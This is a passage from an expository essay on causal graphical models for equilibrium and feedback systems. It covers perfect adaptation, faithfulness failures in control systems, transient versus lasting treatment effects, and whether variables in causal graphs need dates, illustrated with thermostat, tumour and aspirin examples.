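Some relationships at equilibrium seem to have no direction, and statisticians sometimes represent them with plain lines. A chain graph has both lines and arrows, and no route that follows at least one arrow leads back to its starting point. Variables connected by lines form a chain component. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) builds on a causal interpretation that Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson proposed in 2002. In their interpretation, arrows lead from causes to the components they affect. The variables within a component keep influencing one another until their distribution, given those causes, stops changing.

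A Gibbs sampler is one process that could produce such an equilibrium. It updates one variable at a time, drawing the new value from that variable's equilibrium distribution given the current values of its neighbours and direct causes. To intervene on a variable, we stop updating it and hold it at a chosen value. The other variables are still updated from the same distributions as before, so they end up with the same distribution they would have if we had only observed the variable at that value. Equilibrium data therefore show the effects of interventions within a chain component, provided that the system behaves like a Gibbs sampler.

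The data don't reveal whether it does. Suppose Anna's and Ben's moods, measured relative to normal, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At least three different processes would produce exactly this distribution:

- **Taking turns:** Each mood in turn gets a new value with a mean of half the other's mood and a variance of 0.75.
- **Anna follows Ben:** Ben's mood gets a new value with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, regardless of Anna. Anna's then gets a new value with a mean of half of Ben's and a variance of 0.75.
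- **Push and pull:** The moods change continuously. The rate of change of Anna's is −⅔(Anna + Ben) and that of Ben's is 2(Anna − Ben), each with independent noise that adds a variance of 2 per unit of time.

| | Ben's average mood if something keeps Anna's at 2 | Anna's average mood if something keeps Ben's at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 1 |
| Anna follows Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Push and pull | 2 | −2 |

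In the last case, cheering Ben up makes Anna miserable, even though their moods are positively correlated. Someone who recorded both moods once for each of a million such pairs could not tell which row of the table was correct.

Teh and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of an intervention depends on the process, and that intervening on a process other than a Gibbs sampler might leave the system without any equilibrium. They chose the Gibbs sampler because its interventions correspond to simple changes in the graph. The lines between the variable intervened on and its neighbours become arrows pointing away from it, and any arrows into it disappear. This is a good mathematical reason to prefer the Gibbs sampler, but it is not evidence that moods or gardens work this way. For the garden, the Gibbs interpretation would predict that steady extra watering of 1 raises moisture by 0.67, when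 it actually raises it by 2. It would also predict that keeping the soil one unit wetter than normal makes the gardener water 0.21 units more, when it actually has no effect.

Physicists describe interventions at equilibrium in a similar way. Aurell and Del Ferraro (2015), in *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response, and Dynamic cavity*, treat the result of setting a variable as the long-time limit of a response function, which describes how a disturbance at one time affects the system later. They point out that response functions depend on the dynamics at all time scales.

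Teh and colleagues add confounding to the 2002 interpretation. They allow the noise in one chain component to be correlated with the noise in another, and represent this with a double-headed arrow, as in FCI. If the distribution meets certain conditions, which Gaussian distributions satisfy, the graph correctly shows which variables are independent of which. This holds whatever process led to the equilibrium, because the process matters only for interventions. To test the independences, they generated data from three example systems, both directly and with a Gibbs sampler, and found independences consistent with the graphs. They did not compare the predicted effects of interventions with the behaviour of a real system.

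The model also excludes an important kind of confounding, in which two variables have a hidden common cause and one of them influences the other, even indirectly. For example, if beta-carotene has some effect on lung cancer and smoking influences both, the model can represent this only if smoking is recorded.

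## Effects that fade before the system settles

An equilibrium graph leaves out everything that happens before a system settles. A variable can change a great deal in that time and still return to its original value. The graph then has no arrow to that variable from whatever changed it.

### A heated room

Suppose a room has a thermostat that adjusts the heating gradually. T is the room temperature and O the outdoor temperature, both in °C, H is the heating, and time is in hours:

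- Rate of change of T = H − (T − O)
- Rate of change of H = g(20 − T)

The room gains heat from the heating and loses heat in proportion to how much warmer the room is than the air outside. The thermostat turns the heating up when the room is below 20°C and down when it is above, and the positive number g determines how fast. Both rates are zero only when T = 20 and H = 20 − O.

Suppose it is 10°C outside and the room is at rest, so H = 10. The outdoor temperature then drops to 0 and stays there. With g = 0.25, this is what happens:

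| Hours after the drop | Room temperature | Heating | Room temperature if someone holds the heating at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 10 |

At equilibrium, the outdoor temperature O affects the heating H but not the room temperature T. Simon's method gives the same answer. The thermostat's equation contains only T, so we solve it first and get T = 20. The room's equation then gives H = 20 − O. The graph is O → H ← T, with no arrow from O to T.

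But the thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so the heating rose only because the room got cold. By the second equation, a rise of 10 takes 10/g = 40 degree-hours below 20°C, for example ten hours at 16°C. The weather changed first, then the room, then the heating. Someone who watched this and drew O → T → H would be right about how the system works.

The missing arrow from O to T also depends on the thermostat. If someone holds the heating at 10, T = 10 + O, and each one-degree change outdoors changes the indoor temperature by one degree. The equilibrium graph does not show this, which is Dash's objection again. A weak furnace has a similar effect. If its maximum output is 15, the room settles at 15°C when it is 0°C outside.

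The resting values don't depend on g, but the dip does. With g = 0.04 the room falls to 11.0°C. With g = 1 it falls only to 14.5°C, but then overshoots to 20.9°C. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, say that an equilibrium model shows where a feedback loop settles, but not whether it gets there or how it fluctuates. One of their examples is a digital thermostat tuned too aggressively. Suppose ours takes one reading an hour, the room settles between readings, and the thermostat then adds 2 × (20 − T) to the heating. When the outdoor temperature drops to 0, the room alternates between 10°C and 30°C forever. The equilibrium equations are unchanged, so T = 20 is still their only solution.

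### Perfect adaptation

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies this kind of response in general. A variable perfectly adapts to an input if a lasting change in the input affects the variable at first, but the variable returns to its original value as the system settles. The paper focuses mainly on cases where this does not depend on the exact values of the parameters. The heated room is an example, since its temperature returns to 20°C for any positive g.

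They identify perfect adaptation by deriving two graphs from the same differential equations. For the equilibrium graph, they set the rates of change to zero and apply Simon's method. If independent noise enters each equation, a version of this graph also shows which resting values are independent of which. For the dynamic graph, they keep each variable with the equation for its own rate of change. A variable perfectly adapts if the dynamic graph has a path to it from the input but the equilibrium graph does not. In the room, the dynamic graph has paths from O to both T and H, but the equilibrium graph has a path only to H, so T perfectly adapts.

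This result assumes that a path in the dynamic graph produces a response at some time and that the system settles. It also misses some cases. For example, the enzyme reaction adapts perfectly, but the two graphs show this only after someone rewrites the equations.

The bathtub is one of their examples. With the earlier numbers, the inflow is 2, the drain area is 1 and the depth is 4. Doubling the drain area makes the outflow jump to 4, but the water level then falls until the outflow is 2 again. The lasting effect is on the depth, which falls to 1.

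Another example is a viral infection. The virus infects target cells, and the immune response grows whenever there are more than a certain number of infected cells and shrinks whenever there are fewer. That number depends only on how strongly infected cells stimulate the immune response and how quickly it dies away. With simple made-up rates, doubling the production of target cells changes the resting values as follows:

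| Production of target cells | Target cells | Infected cells | Immune response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who compared patients at equilibrium would find the same number of infected cells whatever the supply of target cells. But the extra target cells did cause extra infections for a while, and those infections made the immune response three times as strong.

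The easiest way to detect perfect adaptation is to change the input and record what happens over time. If only equilibrium data are available, Blom and Mooij prove that an experiment can still reveal it, provided that the experimenter knows which differential equation the experiment alters. There are two possible signs:

- The variable whose rate of change the equation gives has the same resting value as before.
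- The experiment changes the resting value of something that is not an effect of that variable in the equilibrium graph.

Both signs can appear in the heated room. Insulating the walls changes the equation for T, but the room still settles at 20°C. Raising the thermostat to 22°C changes the equation for H, but it also changes T, which is not an effect of H in the graph O → H ← T. The method needs a version of faithfulness to learn the graph from data.

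Blom and Mooij also apply these ideas to a well-known dataset of protein measurements from single cells. According to the textbooks, a protein called RAF activates another called MEK, which activates a third called ERK. If the causal graph were RAF → MEK → ERK, a drug that stops MEK from activating ERK would affect only ERK. In the data, the amounts of active RAF and MEK both rose. Blom and Mooij can explain this with a model in which ERK inhibits the start of the chain. When they simulated the model at equilibrium, with and without the drug, a simple causal discovery algorithm gave MEK as a cause of RAF, the reverse of the textbook arrow.

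They do not claim their model is realistic. It does not explain why MEK and ERK are uncorrelated in the measurements, and the real data did not quite meet the algorithm's criteria for the reversed arrow. But the simulation shows that an algorithm can reverse an arrow even when it has correctly identified which resting values are independent.

### Homeostasis and faithfulness

Faithfulness rules out causes that are uncorrelated with their effects. Earlier we said that the thermostat violates it because two effects of cold weather cancel. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that homeostasis, the process by which an organism or device keeps a quantity stable, violates faithfulness in a different way. Two effects cancel only if their strengths match exactly, which strengths picked at random would almost never do. The heated room doesn't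 depend on such a match, because it would still return to 20°C if someone changed g or the insulation.

Faithfulness can also fail in a room that never fully settles. Suppose gusts of wind continually disturb the room temperature, adding independent noise with a variance of 2 per hour. At equilibrium, T has a variance of 1 and H a variance of g, and the two are exactly uncorrelated at any one time, although each affects the other. Kennaway (2015) gives a general reason in *When causation does not imply correlation*. Under mild conditions, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The heating's rate of change is g(20 − T), so H is uncorrelated with T.

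Kennaway simulated a faster controller of the same type, subject to a randomly varying disturbance. In terms of the room, the correlations were:

| | Direct influence? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and room temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and room temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and heating | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. So the only strong correlation was between the two variables that had no direct connection. Kennaway concludes that methods requiring faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems.

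Weinberger thinks these failures do little harm. Suppose a graph of the room has a separate node for each variable at each hour. A chain of arrows leads from a gust at hour 0 to the room temperature at hour 100, but the two are practically uncorrelated. This violates faithfulness, but only because the hour-by-hour graph extends far beyond the time the room takes to settle. The equilibrium graph has no arrow from the weather to the room temperature, so it correctly implies that they are uncorrelated. Weinberger even suggests that causal inference depends on such failures. In a complex system almost everything may affect everything else from moment to moment, and we can find simple causal relationships over longer periods because feedback removes most of these influences.

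This is a good defence of equilibrium graphs as a way to predict resting values. It is less helpful to someone who has records of an unfamiliar system and wants to know how it works, which is Kennaway's concern. For this purpose, Kennaway recommends varying something that ought to affect a variable. If the variable hardly moves, a hidden controller may be holding it steady, and whatever changed to oppose us is probably the controller's output. The results can be puzzling. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might try to work out how the furnace detects candles.

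### The Watt governor

Weinberger's main example of homeostasis is the Watt governor, a device that regulates steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, so less steam reaches the engine. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that, according to the standard equations, the governor does not keep the engine's speed constant when the workload changes, although people usually say it does. A heavier load requires more steam. The valve lets in more steam only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. At equilibrium, speed² × cos(angle) is constant, where the angle is between the arms and the vertical. If a heavier load increases the cosine by 10%, the engine's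 speed falls by about 5%.

The governor therefore removes the effect of a temporary change in load but only part of the effect of a lasting one. A system can recover from a temporary change without a controller. The masses on springs recover after a brief push, and our room would recover from a one-hour cold spell even if someone held the heating at 10. Returning to the same value after a lasting change generally requires more. Our thermostat does it by accumulating past errors, which engineers call integral control. Cruise control in cars uses it too. The governor uses proportional control, in which the response depends only on the present error. If the thermostat also used proportional control, setting the heating to 10 + 4 × (20 − T), the room would settle at 18°C when the outdoor temperature fell from 10 to 0. The equilibrium graph would then need an arrow from O to T.

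From moment to moment, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms, which determines the supply of steam. At equilibrium, however, the load determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed. Weinberger concludes that we should think of the governor as matching the steam to the load, not as fixing the speed. He applies the same reasoning to the body. Temperature and blood pressure vary over the day as the body's needs change, so a doctor who forces either to stay constant may be working against the mechanism that regulates it.

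### Transient and lasting effects on a tumour

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, ask how medical researchers should describe treatments whose effects fade. They use a standard model of a tumour with volume V:

Rate of change of V = rV(1 − V/K).

Here r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, the volume at which the tumour stops growing. With r = 0.16 per day, K = 0.85 and a starting volume of 0.25, the tumour reaches 0.57 on day 10. Suppose a treatment then cuts it back to 0.25. For comparison, suppose another treatment leaves the volume alone on day 10 but lowers the carrying capacity to 0.4:

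| Day | No treatment | Volume cut on day 10 | Carrying capacity lowered on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Eventually | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Cutting the volume delays the tumour's growth by ten days but does not change its final size. It would look like the better treatment in a trial that measured the tumours immediately afterwards, whereas lowering the carrying capacity would look better if they were measured on day 20. By day 60, cutting the volume would appear to have had no effect.

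An effect is normally the difference between treated and untreated outcomes at the same time. Steele and colleagues propose an additional definition, which allows the untreated tumour to start at a different time and from a different state. A treatment has a null effect on the dynamics if, on average, the outcome after treatment follows a course it could have followed without treatment. Cutting the volume has a null effect in this sense because, from day 10 on, the treated volume on day t equals the untreated volume on day t − 10. Lowering the carrying capacity does not, because under the original equation a tumour with a volume of 0.57 always grows.

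To change the dynamics, they say, one has to intervene on something that the system does not affect, such as a parameter. A parameter usually stands for something physical that the model leaves out. For example, an enzyme might determine how strongly one variable affects another, and a drug could change that parameter by blocking the enzyme.

The outdoor temperature plays this role in the heated room, but whether it changes the dynamics depends on which outcome we look at. When the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 0, the room temperature follows exactly the same course as it would if the weather stayed the same and someone briefly switched the heating to 0. The cold weather therefore has a null effect on the dynamics if we look only at the room temperature, but not if we also look at the heating, which settles at 20 instead of 10.

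A patient may care a great deal about effects that this definition counts as null. With a growth rate a tenth as large, the same cut would delay the tumour by 100 days. Repeating the cut every time the tumour reached 0.57 would keep it from ever getting larger. Even a complete cure can count as null, because if a surgeon removes every cancer cell, the volume stays at zero, which is also a resting state of the original equation. Steele and colleagues accept that such null effects may be valuable and are sometimes the right ones to study.

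A lasting effect can also be harmful. In another version of the model, aggressive cells compete with milder ones. With Steele and colleagues' competition strengths, the aggressive cells settle at a volume of 0.70. A treatment that lowered the carrying capacity of the milder cells from 0.8 to 0.2 would eliminate them, and the aggressive cells would then grow to 0.85.

### Decisions about resting states and decisions about the meantime

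The weather temporarily changes the temperature of the heated room, but has no effect on its equilibrium temperature. To justify the claim that the weather has no effect at all, we would need a dynamic model with no path from the weather to the temperature, or measurements frequent enough to rule out a temporary change.

Someone budgeting for a long winter needs only the resting values. The room will average close to 20°C, and the heating will have to supply twice as much heat. But someone whose seedlings die below 15°C needs to know about the dip, which would kill them within the first hour. Choosing between thermostats also requires the dynamic model, because the resting values are the same for every g that lets the room settle.

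A surgeon who plans to remove a tumour in a few days may want a treatment that shrinks it quickly, even if it would grow back within weeks. If nobody plans any further treatment, the size at which the tumour settles matters more.

Weinberger gives road building as an example of perfect adaptation. Adding a lane to a busy highway makes driving quicker, so more people drive, until the road is as congested as before. A city that wants to reduce congestion permanently should therefore try something else, such as charging drivers at busy times. But if it needs faster traffic only for a sporting event next month, a temporary extra lane might be enough. And if it wants to let more people travel, the new lane has a lasting effect even though congestion returns.

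## Whether every variable in a causal graph needs a date

A new lane may relieve congestion next month but not in five years, so we can't say whether it reduces congestion without saying when. Reisach and colleagues think this is true of causal claims in general, and they make the strongest recent case for labeling every variable in a causal graph with the time or times it refers to. If they are right, the undated resting values in an equilibrium graph are at best shorthand for something else.

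### Aspirin and headaches

Textbooks often illustrate causal graphs with aspirin → headache. The arrow means that taking aspirin can change a later headache. There is no arrow from headache to aspirin, which could mean either of two things:

- The headache comes after the aspirin, so it is too late to affect whether the person takes it.
- Headaches do not lead people to take aspirin.

The first claim is true but trivial, and the second is false, since a headache is the usual reason for taking aspirin. An undated graph doesn't show which claim its author meant. Dates remove the ambiguity, as in the earlier chain from headache to aspirin to milder headache. If "aspirin" and "headache" each cover the whole day, the graph needs arrows in both directions.

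Reisach and colleagues argue that arrows don't give the order of two variables when no path of arrows connects them, even if an arrow from aspirin implies that aspirin comes first. If a graph has no connection between coffee and headaches, it could mean that coffee has no effect on later headaches, that headaches have no effect on later coffee drinking, or both.

Reisach and colleagues want dates that are relative to the start of each case. One patient in a trial may take a pill in January and another in March, but what matters is how each feels two hours later. They point out that events within each patient's record happen in some order, even though statisticians often say that records of independent patients have no time structure.

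### Variables that cover several times

Inflation, rainfall and clinical depression all take more than a moment to measure. To date such variables, Reisach and colleagues define a composite variable by four things:

- the times at which a measurement is possible
- how many of those times count in each case
- which ones count, which can vary at random between cases
- a function, such as an average, that combines the measurements into one number

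The combined number must change whenever any one measurement changes. An average meets this condition, but the day's highest temperature does not, because slightly warming a cool morning doesn't change it.

They assume that an "atomic" causal graph underlies the composite variables. In this graph, each variable belongs to a single time and every cause comes before its effects. One composite variable causes another if, in the same case, some measurement that can go into the first affects some measurement that can go into the second.

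This gives two possible reasons why a graph has no cycles. Either the order in time forbids them, which Reisach and colleagues call time-acyclicity, or the order allows them but the necessary effects are absent, which they call effect-acyclicity. Their example is a patient who can receive treatment at hours 0 and 6 and whose symptoms a doctor can measure at hours 4 and 10:

| Treatment | Symptoms | What rules out a cycle |
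|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Hour 10 | Treatment comes first |
| Hour 0 or 6, at random | Hour 4 or 10, at random | Treatment comes first, if no record pairs treatment at 6 with symptoms at 4 |
| Average of both | Average of both | Symptoms at 4 do not affect treatment at 6 |

A reader needs to know how the doctor collected the data to check the first two rows, and something about causes to check the third. If the doctor fixed both doses in advance, there is no cycle. But if the doctor chose the second dose after seeing how the patient responded to the first, treatment and symptoms affect each other, and no graph without cycles can represent the two averages correctly.

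Sometimes a causal cycle is impossible whatever the variables' dates. Solar flares can cause power outages, but outages can't cause solar flares. Reisach and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but say they often involve causes that nobody can intervene on. Even here, whether a flare can cause an outage depends on their dates, because today's flare can't cause yesterday's outage.

They conclude that people who search data for causal graphs should treat the causal order as background knowledge, because otherwise they couldn't know that the variables have a graph without cycles. This seems too strict, since independences can sometimes show which way an arrow points, but dates help to interpret the result. In the survey of weight, Reddit use and exercise, the data indicated that weight affects exercise. But the survey asked whether people are overweight now and whether they exercised in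 the past week, and present weight can't affect last week's exercise. That result makes sense only if present weight is a good proxy for weight a week ago, as it probably is.

### A summary that produces a backward arrow

Reisach and colleagues also give an example in which combining measurements from different times misleads a standard search algorithm. Aspirin at hour 0 cures a headache at hour 2. A separate headache at hour 8 makes people miss work at hour 10. The researcher records only a summary of the two headaches.

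Suppose that half of 1,000 people take aspirin. The early headache affects 20% of them and 80% of the others. The late headache affects half of each group, regardless of who had the early one. Of the people with a late headache, 80% miss work, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the researcher records the total number of headaches, the shares who miss work are as follows:

| Headaches | Took aspirin | Did not take aspirin |
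|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Any number | 50% | 50% |

Aspirin and absence are each correlated with the number of headaches but not with each other. The PC algorithm therefore treats them as independent causes of headaches and draws an arrow from absence at hour 10 to headaches at hours 2 and 8.

The middle row shows how the summary loses information. Aspirin usually prevents the early headache, so if someone took aspirin and had one headache, it was probably the late one, which is the one that keeps people at home.

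Reisach and colleagues attribute the backward arrow to a violation of faithfulness. By their definition, the graph of the three recorded variables is aspirin → headaches → absence, but aspirin and absence are uncorrelated. With these numbers, the graph also violates the causal Markov condition, because the number of headaches does not screen off aspirin from absence.

Knowing the time order therefore isn't enough to fix the problem. Both headaches come after the aspirin and before the absence, so we can apply Pearl's time-ordered procedure to the total number of headaches. It removes the backward arrow but adds a false one from aspirin to absence, since absence still depends on aspirin among people with one headache. Labeling the total "hours 2 and 8" would not help. The researcher needs to record the two headaches as separate variables, and the procedure then gives the correct graph, with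 one arrow from aspirin to the early headache and another from the late headache to absence.

### Unrolling a feedback loop

Unrolling means removing a feedback loop by splitting a variable in time. Reisach and colleagues use caffeine and sleep as one example. People who sleep badly may drink more coffee the next day, which may make them sleep badly again. A graph of weekly averages has arrows in both directions. If we record the values daily instead, Monday night's sleep affects Tuesday's coffee, which affects Tuesday night's sleep. Monday night's sleep may also affect Tuesday night's directly.

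Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people sleep badly on Monday night. On Tuesday, 80% of them drink coffee, compared with 20% of the others. The chances of sleeping badly on Tuesday night are:

| | Coffee on Tuesday | No coffee on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Slept badly on Monday | 60% | 50% |
| Slept well on Monday | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone | 54% | 26% |

Coffee drinkers are 28 percentage points more likely to sleep badly, but most of this difference arises because they were more likely to have slept badly the night before. In the unrolled graph, Monday night's sleep is a common cause of Tuesday's coffee and Tuesday night's sleep. Adjusting for Monday night's sleep gives the true effect of coffee, 10 points.

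The unrolled graph also distinguishes momentary interventions from sustained ones. If the same probabilities apply every day, someone who always drinks coffee will eventually sleep badly on 43% of nights, compared with 29% for someone who never does. This lasting effect of 14 percentage points is larger than the effect of one day's coffee because each bad night makes another more likely. An equilibrium graph of coffee and sleep would give only the lasting effect.

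To get these advantages, someone has to record sleep and coffee every day, and the records still might not go back far enough. If Sunday night's sleep affects both Tuesday's coffee and Tuesday night's sleep, other than through Monday night's sleep, it is another common cause that we should have recorded. Saturday night's might be one too. Reisach and colleagues admit that this could go on forever, so they think that assuming no hidden common causes is harder to justify than people often suppose.

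Adding dates also changes the variables. A doctor who wanted to know how a patient's average coffee consumption affects average sleep now has a graph of particular days. Answering the original question from this graph requires further calculation and the assumption that coffee and sleep affect each other in the same way every day. The direction of the arrow can also depend on which periods the graph includes. A graph of Monday night and Tuesday correctly has an arrow from sleep to coffee, while a graph of Tuesday and Tuesday night correctly has one from coffee to sleep. Reisach and colleagues warn that variables which interact very quickly, such as stock prices or genes, may be hard to unroll into a meaningful graph.

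### Values without a date

In his textbook *Causality*, Judea Pearl does not require time order, on the grounds that relying on temporal information would rule out in advance any case where the order in time is not well defined. Reisach and colleagues quote this reasoning from the 2009 edition and reply that "time is real, however, and there is no escaping it".

This reply is better than it sounds, because a variable can have a date without coming before or after the others. Average coffee consumption this week and average sleep this week both have dates, but neither comes first. The definition of composite variables covers these averages, so a requirement for dates would still allow some of the cases that worry Pearl, but people would have to explain why they think there is no cycle.

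Equilibrium values are harder to date. In the room with a radiator but no thermostat, moving the dial from 2 to 3 raises the resting temperature from 15°C to 20°C. If someone moves the dial at noon and the room then warms at an hourly rate of half the remaining difference, it reaches 17.0°C at one o'clock and 19.6°C at five. The resting temperature is the limit that these temperatures approach. The room eventually stays within any margin of 20°C, however small, and for a margin of 0.1°C this takes about eight hours. Thermometer readings at nine and ten are two estimates of the same resting temperature, which doesn't belong to either time.

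A limit, such as the room's resting temperature, does not fit the definition of a composite variable. Reisach and colleagues require that changing any one measurement changes the variable, but a room briefly warmed at nine o'clock would still settle at 20°C. They would have to replace the resting temperature with the temperature at some late hour to include the radiator in their framework.

Every measurement belongs to some time, but what we estimate from measurements need not. For example, we estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from tosses that happen at particular times, but that chance is not the result of any particular toss.

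Still, bending a coin can change its bias, and opening a window can change a room's resting temperature. The resting temperature is 20°C only while the dial stays at 3, the weather stays at 5°C and the window stays shut. So although the resting temperature has no date, it depends on conditions that have to last longer than the room takes to settle. A graph that includes the resting temperature should state this, because its users need to know it.

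### Graphs that assume a timescale

In *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models*, Weinberger takes a position between these two. He agrees that an undated arrow between changing quantities is ambiguous. In statistics, a variable has only one value in each case, so we need more than one variable to describe the depth of water that is one metre deep at noon and half a metre deep an hour later. But he thinks undated graphs usually have a definite meaning, because their variables all refer to the same time. He traces this practice to the simultaneous equations of economics, in which current supply and demand determine the current price.

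It sounds as though such equations describe simultaneous causation. Weinberger gives two interpretations on which they do not. The limit interpretation is about the effect over an arbitrarily short interval, and the steady-state interpretation is about the effect once everything has settled. For the radiator, they give different answers:

| Meaning of dial → temperature | Effect of moving the dial from 2 to 3 |
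|---|---|
| Temperature one hour later | 2.0°C warmer |
| Temperature five hours later | 4.6°C warmer |
| Limit interpretation | Starts warming by 2.5°C an hour |
| Steady-state interpretation | 5°C warmer |

Weinberger prefers the steady-state interpretation. Suppose someone reads the dial and the thermometer at the same time, say ten in the evening. The dial's position at ten did not cause the temperature at ten. But if the dial has not moved since earlier in the day, its position at ten is the same as its earlier position, which did cause that temperature. If the temperature has also stopped changing, the two readings show the dial's lasting effect, even if nobody knows exactly how long the room took to settle.

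Both conditions matter. The garden did not meet the first, because one evening's watering was a poor guide to the watering on earlier evenings.

So simultaneous equations describe adjustments that are fast compared with the time between observations. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, shows this by unrolling the bathtub. With the earlier numbers, the inflow is 2 and the outflow is the square root of the pressure, which equals the depth. If the depth starts at 1 and we update it once a minute, the first few minutes look like this:

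| Minute | Depth | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Within each of the first four rows, depth determines pressure and pressure determines outflow. These variables have the same date because pressure and outflow adjust almost instantly. Depth changes more slowly, so the next depth depends on the present depth, the inflow and the outflow. The dates separate the fast adjustments from the slow one, but we can't tell from them whether depth causes pressure or the reverse.

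The timescale can also determine which arrows a graph needs. In an example that Weinberger takes from Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher, the wheat harvest depends on rainfall and on how many acres farmers plant. The harvest has practically no effect on rainfall over a few years, but agriculture affects the climate over a century, so a graph for that longer timescale would need an arrow back to rainfall. Both graphs could use the same variable names.

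Observing a system too infrequently can make it hard to tell which way a causal arrow points. Weinberger borrows another example from Kevin Hoover, in which a drunk wanders home and a worried friend follows at a distance, speeding up whenever the gap gets too large. Someone who watches for only a few seconds might not notice that the two stay together, while someone who checks their positions every half hour would notice but might not be able to tell who is following whom.

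Weinberger's position seems right about most undated graphs. It explains how they can be useful and why their users can go wrong by applying them at another timescale. It requires modellers to say more about time than they often do, though not to give each variable a separate date.

### What still divides the two sides

If everyone stated the timescale and whether interventions are momentary or sustained, defenders and critics of undated variables would agree about the temperature of the room with the radiator at every hour. They could still disagree about whether the arrow from the dial to the resting temperature represents a causal relationship of its own or abbreviates many dated ones.

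This makes little practical difference for the radiator, but it matters more for the masses on springs, whose equilibrium graph has arrows in both directions. Reisach and colleagues think the crucial step in using a graph without cycles is to define variables that allow one, so they would look for different variables. Someone who only wants to know where the masses will come to rest has good reason to keep the cycle, because dated positions would take more measurements and a longer calculation to get the same answer.

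Reisach and colleagues might also disagree with Weinberger about whether an atomic graph always exists. They assume that in such a graph every cause comes strictly before its effects. The unrolled bathtub doesn't qualify, since depth and pressure have the same date. We could measure often enough to see pressure lag behind depth, but some faster adjustment might then look simultaneous. Weinberger doubts that more detail would ever make causal graphs independent of timescale. To build a graph, we have to assume that some variables are independent of others, and he argues that such assumptions may hold at one timescale and fail at another. He leaves open whether a description at arbitrarily short timescales could avoid assumptions about how the system behaves in the longer run.

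Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that we have to match interventions in a causal model with actions in the world before the model can predict what will really happen. Sometimes we need a date to do this. Suppose someone plans to give everybody exactly one headache. If it is the early one, 20% of people will miss work, and if it is the late one, 80% will, whether or not they took aspirin. The graph with the false arrow from aspirin to absence predicts 68% for people who took aspirin and 32% for the rest, which is wrong whichever headache they get.

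But a date doesn't always help. In Mooij's bathtub, three ways of keeping the depth at 1 led to different combinations of outflow and pressure. All three could start at noon and last forever, so to predict the result we would still have to know which one someone used.
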